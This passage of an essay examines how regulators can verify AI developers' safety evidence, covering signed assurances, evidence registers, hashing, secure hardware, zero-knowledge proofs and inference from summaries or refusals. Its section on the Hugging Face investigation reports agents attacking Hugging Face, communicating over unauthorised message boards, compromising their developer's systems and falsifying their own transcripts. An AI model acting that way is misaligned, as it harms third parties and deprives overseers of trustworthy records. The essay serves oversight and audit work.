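- it had not artificially suppressed the capabilities that METR was measuring;
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results;
- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically;
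- it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work inside the company.

METR disclosed that it had not verified these statements and had assumed for its assessment that they were true. It had little choice but to rely on them, since an outsider can't easily check most of them.

The wording of an assurance matters because a developer can truthfully deny "direct" pressure even if another part of the training had the same effect indirectly. The reliability of a "no known evidence" answer depends on who gave it and whether they asked the right team. Anthropic corrected an early answer about training pressure in 2025, and it probably did not yet know the truth about its own model when it gave that answer. A checklist should therefore require the developer to name the teams it consulted and the records it examined.

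The public may not see the exact wording of a developer's assurances. In an online comment about METR's published GPT-5 report, Sato said that METR's redactions included the additional details and specific language of the checklist. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers could learn that OpenAI had given assurances but could not check them for loopholes.

A checklist can be more useful to a regulator than to METR, because a false answer to a regulator may lead to a fine, as it can in the EU and California. The signature also gives one person a strong reason to check the answers before signing. But a signed checklist doesn't protect the regulator from honest mistakes, and a developer that has decided to hide a disastrous result might well sign a false statement too.

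The regulator should test what it can and use the developer's assurances for the rest. METR did something like this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied updated answers to an earlier questionnaire, but it also gave METR access to the final model and the model's raw written reasoning.

In the invented case, the regulator asks the developer's head of testing to sign this statement: "The register lists every run of every test named in the report, including runs that failed or were stopped." The regulator also requires her to correct the statement within five days of learning that it is wrong.

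### Interviews and whistleblowers

The register names who ran each test, so the regulator can choose whom to interview. The regulator should interview people separately and ask open questions, such as which results surprised them, which tests they stopped early and which tests they expected to find in the report but didn't. It should include some junior staff and some former staff, because they may know about abandoned tests and have less reason to protect the report.

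Companies often want to choose which employees assessors interview. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the employees Apollo's assessors can speak to, and that Transluce can talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Assessors working under these rules are unlikely to reach an engineer who thinks the report left something out, though OpenAI may simply want to send the people who know most about the subject.

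That engineer may contact the regulator on her own. A whistleblower is especially valuable for finding missing tests, because she can describe a record that the regulator didn't know to ask for. She may also be wrong, perhaps because she saw an early result that the developer later traced to a software fault, or because she has a grievance against her manager. The regulator should treat her report as a reason to request the record, and then judge the record itself.

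A regulator following up a whistleblower's report needs to request records without revealing who she is. If she is one of three people who knew about a test on 4 March, asking for "the test of 4 March" more or less identifies her to the company. The regulator can instead ask for every job that her whole department ran in February and March, and find the test among them. A lack of whistleblowers is very weak evidence that there is no problem, since most employees who know about one probably never report it.

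### Repeating the tests

A regulator that doubts a result can try to reproduce it, using the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same software around the model. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, direct access to the models' written reasoning. Early versions help testers find dangers before release, but they are less useful for checking a published result because the final model may behave differently.

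Even with the right version, two honest runs will rarely give identical results. Suppose the developer reports 2 dangerous answers to 200 questions, and the regulator gets 9 out of 200. If the true rate were the same in both runs, the developer would get 2 or fewer of the 11 dangerous answers only about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to ask for the original transcripts and run the test again with 1,000 questions, though it doesn't prove cheating.

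Getting the same result when a test is repeated shows that the model can produce the reported score, but not that the developer ran the test when it says it did, or that it didn't run other tests with worse results. Repeating a test also doesn't help verify an incident that happened once, under conditions that nobody can fully recreate.

### Fixing the records with a hash

The simplest cryptographic tool that can help with authenticity is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Hashing takes little enough computation to use on every transcript. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character string whatever the file's length. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

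The developer and the regulator would use it like this:

1. When a test ends, the developer's software calculates the hash of the transcript and adds it to the register.
2. The developer calculates a hash of the whole register and sends it to the regulator, which records the date.
3. Later, the regulator asks for the register, recalculates its hash and checks that it matches the one on file.
4. The regulator draws its random sample, asks for those transcripts, and checks their hashes against the register.

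If everything matches, the developer hasn't changed the register or the sampled transcripts since the date in step 2. The regulator gets this assurance without having to store any secrets beforehand, because nobody can work back from a hash to a long transcript. (If a record is so short that someone could guess it, such as "pass" or "fail", the developer should add a random string before hashing it.)

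A variant called a Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. For 2,000 transcripts this takes eleven rounds, so the developer can prove that a given transcript was in the register by supplying about eleven hashes, without showing the other entries. This could be useful if an outside expert is allowed to see one transcript but not the full list.

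A hash doesn't show that a transcript was true or that the register was complete. A developer that omits 20 tests and then hashes the register has permanently fixed an incomplete list. If the developer sends the hash on the day it files the report, it has had months to alter the records. Sending a new hash every day shortens that time to a few hours, and registering each test before it starts means that a missing result leaves a visible gap. Neither measure will catch a test that the developer ran entirely outside the system.

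### Tests inside secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area whose contents the rest of the computer can't read or change. The chip can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about what is running inside. A developer and a regulator that don't fully trust each other could use such a chip to run a test:

1. They agree on the test program, and each calculates its hash.
2. The developer loads the program and the model into the sealed area.
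3. The chip calculates the hashes of what the developer loaded.
4. The regulator sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't submit the result of an old run.
5. The program runs the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the hashes, the random number and the result.
6. The regulator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the hashes against the program and model that it expected.

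A valid statement shows that this program, run on this model, produced this result. The regulator doesn't see the model's weights, and the developer doesn't need to see the test questions. If every run requires a new random number, the regulator can also count the runs, which makes it harder for the developer to repeat a test until it goes well.

The slowdown seems tolerable. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the secure mode slowed most typical language model queries by less than about 7%. Tests of AI agents pose a larger practical difficulty, because many involve several machines and a simulated internet. All of these would have to be inside the sealed area for the attestation to cover the whole test.

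The attestation doesn't show that the test was good, or that customers use the model with that hash. It also depends on the chip being secure, and here the chip is in the developer's own building. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could use less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from several makers' sealed areas and forge attestations. A regulator worried about deliberate fraud should therefore keep the machine on its own premises or at a neutral site.

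### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to test scores in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a hash and prevents the developer from switching weights later. It then runs the test and produces, along with the answers, a proof that those weights gave those answers and that the answers earn the stated score. The regulator checks the proof on its own computer, usually far faster than the developer can produce it.

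Its big advantage over secure hardware is that the regulator doesn't have to trust a chip or the building it is in. If the proof checks out, then for practical purposes the committed model did produce that score.

These proofs require a great deal of computation, however. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that each proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took under 15 minutes to generate and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Later systems may well be faster, but at 15 minutes each, proofs for 2,000 short questions would take one machine about three weeks. Frontier models are probably many times larger, and an agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer than a short question. Such systems also usually replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a close copy of the model rather than the model itself.

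Like an attestation, the proof doesn't show that the developer sells the same model it tested, that the test is useful, or that no other tests gave worse scores. It also can't cover a score that depends on a human expert's opinion of an answer. A regulator that can demand the weights has little need of such proofs for now. They might eventually suit a foreign regulator or a member of the public, whom the developer would never allow to access its computers.

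### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, three outside researchers had to check under great time pressure whether OpenAI's evidence was complete. They were investigating how the company's agents had come to attack Hugging Face in July. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they received, when they received it and what they never saw. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but they spent six, over three visits.

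The first visit ran from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the main message board the agents had used to communicate. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was.

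On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They were willing to continue without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take substantial extra time.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators learned how OpenAI had selected the roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI had searched for signs of intrusion steps it already knew about, so it could easily have missed an agent that had done something else. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of those agents. OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

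The investigators discovered this because they had a second record, the message board, that OpenAI had not filtered in the same way. A sample drawn from the 285 transcripts could not have revealed it. Fifteen messages is a small sample, but finding only three of the 15 authors was enough to show that a lot was missing.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote the message and probably identified the agent behind six others. With one failure in 100, the true gap could be as large as about 5%, so the set now included nearly all the relevant agents. Many transcripts still lacked some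 of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimated that they had slightly over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

The message board was also incomplete, because agents had communicated elsewhere too. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal system. This was consistent with the investigators' understanding, but they did not check it carefully. They also relied on OpenAI's word for some other facts, including that no critical step had happened during a period of about ten days for which they had almost no records.

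Because the transcripts had no times for individual actions, Wijk and colleagues estimated them from clues in the text. They also checked these estimates by asking OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within minutes. A regulator can do the same by recording its own answer before asking the developer for a few true values, so that the developer can't adjust them to fit the regulator's answer.

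### Records that the model falsified

On the third visit, the investigators discovered that the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which an earlier automated search had missed. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated, and thought the true share was somewhat higher. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

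Records can be false even when no employee lies. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was untrue, but the records still contained false passages. Hashing the files on the day of the attack would only have preserved the falsified versions. When a model under test can affect the record of its own behaviour, the regulator needs to compare that record with a second log from a system the model can't reach. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

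The length of the transcripts was another difficulty. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. One person working full-time would need about seven years to read a sample of 277 transcripts of that length, so the fifteen minutes per transcript in the invented case is enough only for short tests.

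The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the attackers. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators never caught one lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if one had.

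A regulator in the same position should at least use a model from a different developer. The regulator can't send one company's secrets to a rival's servers, but it could run a model with freely available weights on its own machines. People should still read some randomly chosen passages in full to estimate how often the software misses something.

### The dispute over scope

OpenAI decided which period the investigators could cover. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both activities were out of scope.

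The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. They could ask which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. They could not investigate whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI's own report covered more, but the investigators neither saw it before publication nor checked its claims. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

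The day before the investigators reached their agreement, METR published a description of what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches through the training data and the ability to run every model involved, and adds that the work could take weeks or months. The investigators got nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers or search its training data. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers.

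Critics have concluded that the investigation was neither complete nor truly independent. OpenAI set the investigation's limits, controlled access and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators disclosed this arrangement. Mother Jones pointed to the short visits and the investigators' reliance on AI agents whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. Some people would also argue that the investigators should have refused to take part on those terms.

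The investigators had already addressed some of this. Like METR in its Frontier Risk Report, they acknowledged that the need for good relations with companies affected their judgement calls. They had worried in particular about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, but they stood by their substantive claims. They also thought OpenAI had set a strong precedent by bringing them in during its own investigation and giving them more data when they asked.

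The critics are right about the scope, since studying one week in July can't show what happened in May. But the accusation that OpenAI only wanted a favourable report fits poorly with what it did between the visits. It repeated the investigators' check, confirmed that most of the activity was missing and supplied the rest, when it could have published the version based on 285 transcripts with its limitations. If the investigators had refused the terms, the public would probably know less about the attack, and might not know that the agents had falsified records.

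Their defence would be much weaker coming from a regulator, which doesn't need an invitation. A regulator should set the period itself, starting from the earliest sign of trouble, and extend it back when the evidence points to earlier problems. The transcript from 26 June already showed an agent discovering a message board that other agents were using, so a regulator would have asked for the records from before that date.

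The assessments OpenAI announced in November leave it with similar control. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Apollo gets four months inside the company, far longer than six days, but OpenAI can withhold information from it on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. A regulator that accepts such terms should at least insist that the register list each withheld item and the ground for withholding it, so that the regulator knows how much evidence it hasn't seen.

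## What a regulator can infer from a summary or a refusal

A regulator that knows how much evidence is missing must still decide what to believe about the model. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, will normally have only the developer's own summaries of its internal-use assessments. The European Commission could have even less if a developer chooses to pay a fine rather than hand over its transcripts. A summary or a refusal can be evidence about the model, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the developer would have done if its results had been worse.

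### Five passes out of how many?

Suppose a safe model passes a test nine times out of ten, and an unsafe model passes it six times out of ten. Before seeing any results, the regulator thinks the developer's model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer then sends a summary listing five runs, all passes.

If the developer ran the test only five times, or the regulator chose the five runs at random, the calculation is simple. A safe model gets five passes in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.590. An unsafe model does so with probability 0.6⁵, or 0.078. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is safe is now:

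0.590 / (0.590 + 0.078) = 0.88

Now suppose the developer ran the test ten times and picked five passes to report. It can do this whenever at least five of the ten runs were passes. That happens more than 99.9% of the time with a safe model, but it also happens 83% of the time with an unsafe one. The probability that the model is safe is therefore:

0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.8338) = 0.55

The second summary barely changes the regulator's initial estimate of 50%, even though the two summaries could be identical and every statement in both could be true. If the developer had picked its five passes from twenty runs, the regulator would have learned almost nothing.

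The regulator would do much better if it knew the results of all ten runs:

| Passes in ten runs | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 9 | 91% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 6 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

A developer with any of these results could truthfully report five passes.

The regulator usually doesn't know whether the developer picked its results. If it thinks the developer is equally likely to have run five tests and reported them all or to have run ten and picked five to report, the probability of safety is 64%. This is closer to the 55% for picked results than to the 88% for full reporting, because a developer that picks its results is much more likely to have five passes to report.

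Developers can report a favorable selection of test results without being dishonest. An engineer who gets a bad result may suspect a software fault, find one, fix it and run the test again. She is less likely to look for faults after a good result, so faults that make the model look safer than it is are more likely to go uncorrected. Everyone involved may believe that they reported the valid runs.

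A regulator that can get only one more fact should ask for the total number of runs. If it can choose five runs at random itself and all five pass, the figure is 88% again, however many runs there were.

### The argument that silence gives a developer away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave reasons to think that a regulator might not need to ask for evidence. They considered a seller that knows how good its product is and can either prove it to a buyer or keep quiet, but can't fake the proof.

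In a simple model, every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and wants the regulator to think its score is as high as possible. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 gains by showing its score. The developers that stay silent then all score below 50, and their average is 25. Once the regulator realises this, every developer above 25 gains by showing its score too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this process unravelling.

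The same reasoning applies to the five passes. A developer whose ten runs all passed would have reported all ten. A fully sceptical regulator who knows there were ten runs but sees only five reported will assume the other five failed and put the probability of safety at 0.7%. A developer with eight passes would therefore do better to report all ten runs.

The argument holds only if the regulator knows the evidence exists and can verify it, the developer loses nothing by showing it, and the regulator is sceptical enough about silence. Any of these conditions may fail for AI developers. If they always held, regulators would hardly need legal powers to obtain evidence, because developers would volunteer it.

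Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure itself harms the discloser, silence doesn't always mean the worst result. Suppose that showing a score does a developer as much harm as losing 30 points, perhaps because rivals will learn how its test works. A developer that shows a score of 55 ends up with the equivalent of 25, and may do better to stay silent. In this example, developers that score below 60 stay silent. Their average score is 30, so a developer with exactly 60 ends up with 30 whether or not it shows its score. The silent group therefore includes some developers that are better than average, and a regulator that treated all silent developers as the worst would be badly wrong about most of them.

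The developer loses much less by showing its evidence only to the regulator, in closed review. If the loss falls from 30 points to 5, the dividing line between silence and disclosure falls from 60 to 10, and the average silent developer scores only 5. Refusing to show evidence to a regulator that can keep it secret is therefore much more suspicious than refusing to publish it.

In 1985, Ronald Dye studied a different problem, in which the reader may not know whether the evidence exists. Suppose one developer in four never ran the test and can't prove that it didn't. A developer with a bad score can then stay silent and hope the regulator assumes it never ran the test. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the dividing line between silence and disclosure is now about 33. Half of the silent developers never ran the test, and their models would have averaged 50. The other half are hiding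 scores below 33, which average about 17. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, so it gives every silent developer their combined average of 33, which is far too generous to a developer that scored 10.

Developers can't hide a bad result by denying that they ran a test if the regulator knows which tests exist. An evidence register with automatic serial numbers would help, as would requiring developers to run certain tests. Without such a requirement, a developer that expects a bad result can skip the test and truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger.

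### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Even when evidence is verifiable and everyone knows it exists, developers will disclose all of it only if they expect the regulator to treat silence as a sign of unfavorable evidence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simple laboratory game to test whether people interpret silence this way.

In each round, one player (the sender) saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show the number to the other player (the receiver) or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more the higher the guess was, and the receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the number. If both players reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom expected, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent.

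The senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling was only partial. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected the others to do. Senders who expected higher guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. For example, if senders hide every 1 and 2, the right guess after silence is 1.5, and a receiver who guesses 2.5 in effect rewards the sender for hiding a bad number.

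A regulator's staff have a harder task than the receivers in the laboratory, although they have more experience and have lawyers who can remind them that companies have their own interests. The receivers knew that the number was between 1 and 5 and that the sender had seen it, whereas an official reading a safety summary may not know what the missing tests measured or how bad a result could be.

The finding about feedback is probably the most useful one for a regulator. An official who accepts a summary and never sees the transcripts doesn't find out whether she was too trusting, so she could make the same mistake for years. She can get feedback by writing down what she expects a withheld passage to contain before she sees the full version. In the invented case, she could compare her guesses with the text of the developer's 40 redactions. This would give her a better idea of how to read the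 next developer's summary, which she may not be able to check.

### What drug companies left out

Researchers have studied how companies summarise bad news by comparing drug companies' public statements with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. When the FDA won't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For many years it did not normally publish these letters, so investors and doctors relied on the company's description of them.

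In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and his colleagues compared 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 with the companies' press releases. They divided each document into statements and looked for matches. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the press release contained none of the FDA's statements. The press releases included 93 of the letters' 687 statements, or 14%. The FDA had asked for a new clinical trial in 32 of the letters, and 19 of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

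Karst and Torrente (2015), lawyers who write about the FDA, complained in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the study offered statistics with little context. Some context does favour the companies. A press release is short, and Lurie and his colleagues themselves did not expect one to cover everything in a letter. Counting statements also gives a minor point about labelling the same weight as a serious safety problem. But the companies were hardly more open about the serious problems. According to the FDA, they left out 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy, almost the same share as for all statements. In seven of the letters the agency reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its press release, though even a very short release has room for a sentence about deaths.

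Companies disclose good news much more often than bad news. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*, describes another study by FDA researchers, who found that companies had publicly disclosed 222 of 249 new applications, or 89%. The agency sometimes refuses to review an application because it is too deficient. According to Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and only 35 of the agency's 644 reasons for them. A general preference for secrecy doesn't explain the difference very well, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep an application secret.

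In July 2025 the FDA began publishing its rejection letters, with trade secrets removed, and complained that companies often misrepresented its reasons. Companies now had a new reason to be accurate, since anyone could compare their announcements with the letters. Analysts interviewed for BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* thought companies had become more forthcoming. Disc Medicine released its rejection letter with its announcement. These are impressions, however, and one analyst said she had not seen a formal quantitative study of the policy's effect.

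The FDA has also interrupted its publication of rejection letters. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reports that the agency suspended publication in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, then released 14 more letters in July. By November the agency appeared to have paused again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. A company has less reason to summarise its letter fairly if it doubts that the letter will be published.

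### The missing antidepressant trials

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Companies must report all such trials to the FDA to get a drug approved, and they send it the plan for each trial before the trial begins. The FDA therefore knows about trials that went badly, even if the company doesn't publish them.

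The later paper *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) restates the results of the 74 trials in the agency's files. Companies published nearly all of the successful trials accurately. Of the 37 trials that the agency did not consider successful, they published only four (11%) in agreement with the agency's conclusion. They did not publish most of the other 33 in journals, and they presented the rest as successes.

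The omissions made the drugs look better than they were. In the agency's data, patients taking the drugs improved by an average of 0.31 standard deviations more than patients taking a placebo. In the journals the figure was 0.41, about a third higher. The distortion varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that switching from the journals to the agency's data lowered the apparent effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone. The drugs still did better than a placebo in both sets of data, so a reader of the journals would have correctly concluded that they helped but overestimated how much.

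Turner and colleagues then looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had published seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials accurately (47%), up from 11%. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the agency's files. This gap disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the agency had clearly approved.

The case of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, closely resembles the example of the five passes. The agency's files contained seven trials, two of which had succeeded. The company published only those two. A doctor who read both articles carefully would have found no sign of the five failed trials.

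The maker of another drug, desvenlafaxine, published two unsuccessful trials but combined them in a single article. The article also used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out, under which the combined result was statistically significant. The separate results, which were not significant, appeared on the fifth page of the results section. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examines 105 antidepressant trials for the same practice. An AI developer could easily do something similar by averaging a test its model failed with several easier ones it passed. The average would be correct but could hide the failure, so a regulator also needs the result of each test.

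Even a regulator with complete files may not read them in full. A drug company's application can run to tens of thousands of pages, and the opinion article *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* argues that drug regulators lack the staff to check it all and have to trust the companies' summaries and tables. Its example is muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that an FDA advisory committee recommended in 2005. Independent researchers then analysed the trial data and found that the company's analyses were flawed and the drug was harmful.

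### How far the drug studies apply to AI

Like drug companies, AI developers run the tests, gain from good results and write the summaries, so they are probably also tempted to leave out bad results. But a regulator can't assume that a developer's summary leaves out 86% of them, because that figure describes drug companies.

The drug companies in these studies were mostly addressing investors and doctors, and had told the FDA about the failed trials. A regulator who receives a developer's summary may later demand the original and, under some laws, can seek a fine for a false statement. Summaries written for regulators are therefore probably more complete than press releases, although a fine for false statements does little to prevent a summary that misleads only by omission.

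Nobody seems to have compared a large number of AI developers' summaries with the evidence behind them. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest, and they are fairly reassuring about redactions. Anthropic disclosed flaws in the SHADE-Arena experiments to METR only in private, and those flaws probably made Claude Opus 4.6 look better at hidden sabotage than it was. An omission from a safety report therefore doesn't always make the model look safer. But Anthropic invited METR in, which a company with a lot to hide would have been less likely to do, so these reviews are weak evidence about developers that have never let an outsider compare their summaries with the underlying evidence.

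AI developers also have mixed motives that drug companies mostly don't, because a dangerous capability can be a selling point. A developer might be happy to report that its model is very good at finding security flaws, since customers will pay for that, but reluctant to report that the model ignores instructions. A regulator should expect selective reporting to be strongest for results that would embarrass the developer with both customers and officials.

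Selecting favorable results is also much easier with AI tests than with drug trials. The typical trial of a newer antidepressant had about 440 patients, which limits how often a company can repeat it. An AI developer may be able to run a short test a hundred times in an afternoon, and usually no regulator has the test plan in advance.

The most encouraging finding from the drug studies is that reporting improved after medical journals, and then US law, began requiring companies to register their trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of the improvement anyway. Their evidence covers the efficacy, but not the safety, of a single class of drugs. They also note that the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for unreported trials. An AI regulator shouldn't expect too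 much from registers if it never penalises companies for leaving out tests.

### Getting more out of a summary

A regulator with only a summary can work out how much the missing results could change the reported failure rate. Suppose a developer reports that its filters stopped 485 of 500 dangerous requests, a failure rate of 3%, but its register lists 600 requests. If the filters failed on all of the other 100, the true rate would be 115 in 600, or about 19%. If they stopped all 100, it would be 2.5%.

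The regulator's next step depends on the developer's safety argument. If the model would still be low-risk at a 19% failure rate, the regulator can proceed without the missing 100 results. If the argument needs a rate below 5%, 15 failures among the missing 100 would defeat it. In that case, the regulator should refuse to rely on the 3% figure until it has seen the missing results.

A regulator can also ask for the developer's worst results instead of its typical ones. In the example with ten runs, five passes chosen by the developer were almost no evidence of safety. But if the developer hands over the worst of the ten runs and it passed, all ten must have passed, and the probability of safety is 98%. A developer that cheated by handing over a better run would be making a false statement, which is riskier for it than leaving something out.

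A summary that says "The model generally behaved well" is too vague for anyone to prove false. A single transcript could contradict the statement "In none of the 2,000 transcripts did the model conceal an action from the person supervising it", so a developer that has read its own transcripts will hesitate to make it unless it is true. If a developer declines to replace a vague statement with a specific one like this, the regulator has some reason to suspect that the transcripts contain a counterexample, though it may only be that nobody has read them all.

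### Holding a refusal against the developer

A refusal is harder to interpret than a summary. Lawyers call it an adverse inference when someone concludes that evidence was probably unfavourable because the party that had it would not produce it. The classic example is the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to be valued, and the shop kept the stones. Because the goldsmith would not produce the jewel in court, the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality when deciding how much the goldsmith owed the boy.

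If someone refuses to produce a jewel, it is reasonable to infer that the jewel is valuable, because someone with a cheap one would have produced it. More generally, a refusal is evidence against a developer only to the extent that a developer with good results would be less likely to refuse. Suppose the regulator thinks a set of transcripts is equally likely to be good or bad for the developer. Suppose also that developers with good transcripts refuse to show them 10% of the time, perhaps to avoid setting a precedent, and developers with bad ones refuse 60% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability that the transcripts are bad from 50% to 86%.

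Now suppose a law forbids the developer to hand over the transcripts. Every law-abiding developer refuses, whatever the transcripts contain, so the probability stays at 50%. A regulator that counted the refusal as a sign of guilt would be reasoning incorrectly and treating the developer unfairly.

Before drawing any conclusion from a refusal, the regulator should find out how strong the developer's reason is. It should ask for specific evidence that it knows exists, that it has the power to obtain, and that the developer controls. It should also offer a way to resolve the developer's stated objection. A developer worried about trade secrets can show its evidence in closed review, and one worried about a contractor's privacy can delete the name. If the developer still refuses, the regulator has good grounds to think the stated worry was not the real reason.

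US trade law has a similar rule for officials who calculate import duties. If a foreign company doesn't supply the information they ask for, they may use other available facts. They may choose facts unfavourable to the company only if it failed to cooperate to the best of its ability. A company that tried hard but couldn't find its records is treated more leniently than one that ignored the request.

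A developer can lawfully refuse a regulator's request on some grounds, including legal privilege and, in some circumstances, the right not to incriminate oneself. Penalising people for using such a right would make it nearly worthless. Foreign privacy or national security law may also prevent a developer from sending a file abroad. The regulator should check that the ground covers everything the developer has withheld, and that the developer didn't create the ground to avoid disclosure, for instance by signing a confidentiality contract a week after the request.

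A regulator should also be careful about what it infers from missing records. In US federal civil cases, a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. If an AI developer deleted its transcripts after 30 days under a routine policy, before anyone had asked for them, it may have been careless, but the deletion is weak evidence about what the transcripts contained.

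When a lawful ground for withholding evidence rules out an adverse inference, the regulator can leave that evidence out and ask whether the rest supports the developer's conclusion. It doesn't have to assume that the missing evidence was good. If the remaining evidence isn't enough, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that has to demonstrate compliance may fail for lack of evidence. If the attorney general of California has to prove a violation in court, the same gap helps the developer, so an adverse inference matters more there.

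A regulator should also draw inferences mainly about the subject of the missing evidence. If a developer refuses to show how its model answered questions about pathogens, the regulator may conclude that the safeguards against such answers are probably weak, but it has learned much less about whether the model sabotages its users' work.

Suppose the developer in the invented case had refused to hand over 60 of the 2,000 transcripts, for several reasons. It says 25 of them would reveal the secret method behind its new test, and it turns down an offer to let two officials read them in a secure room. The regulator counts all 25 as failures, so the evidence no longer supports the conclusion that the risk is low. It tells the developer it will reconsider if it gets to read them.

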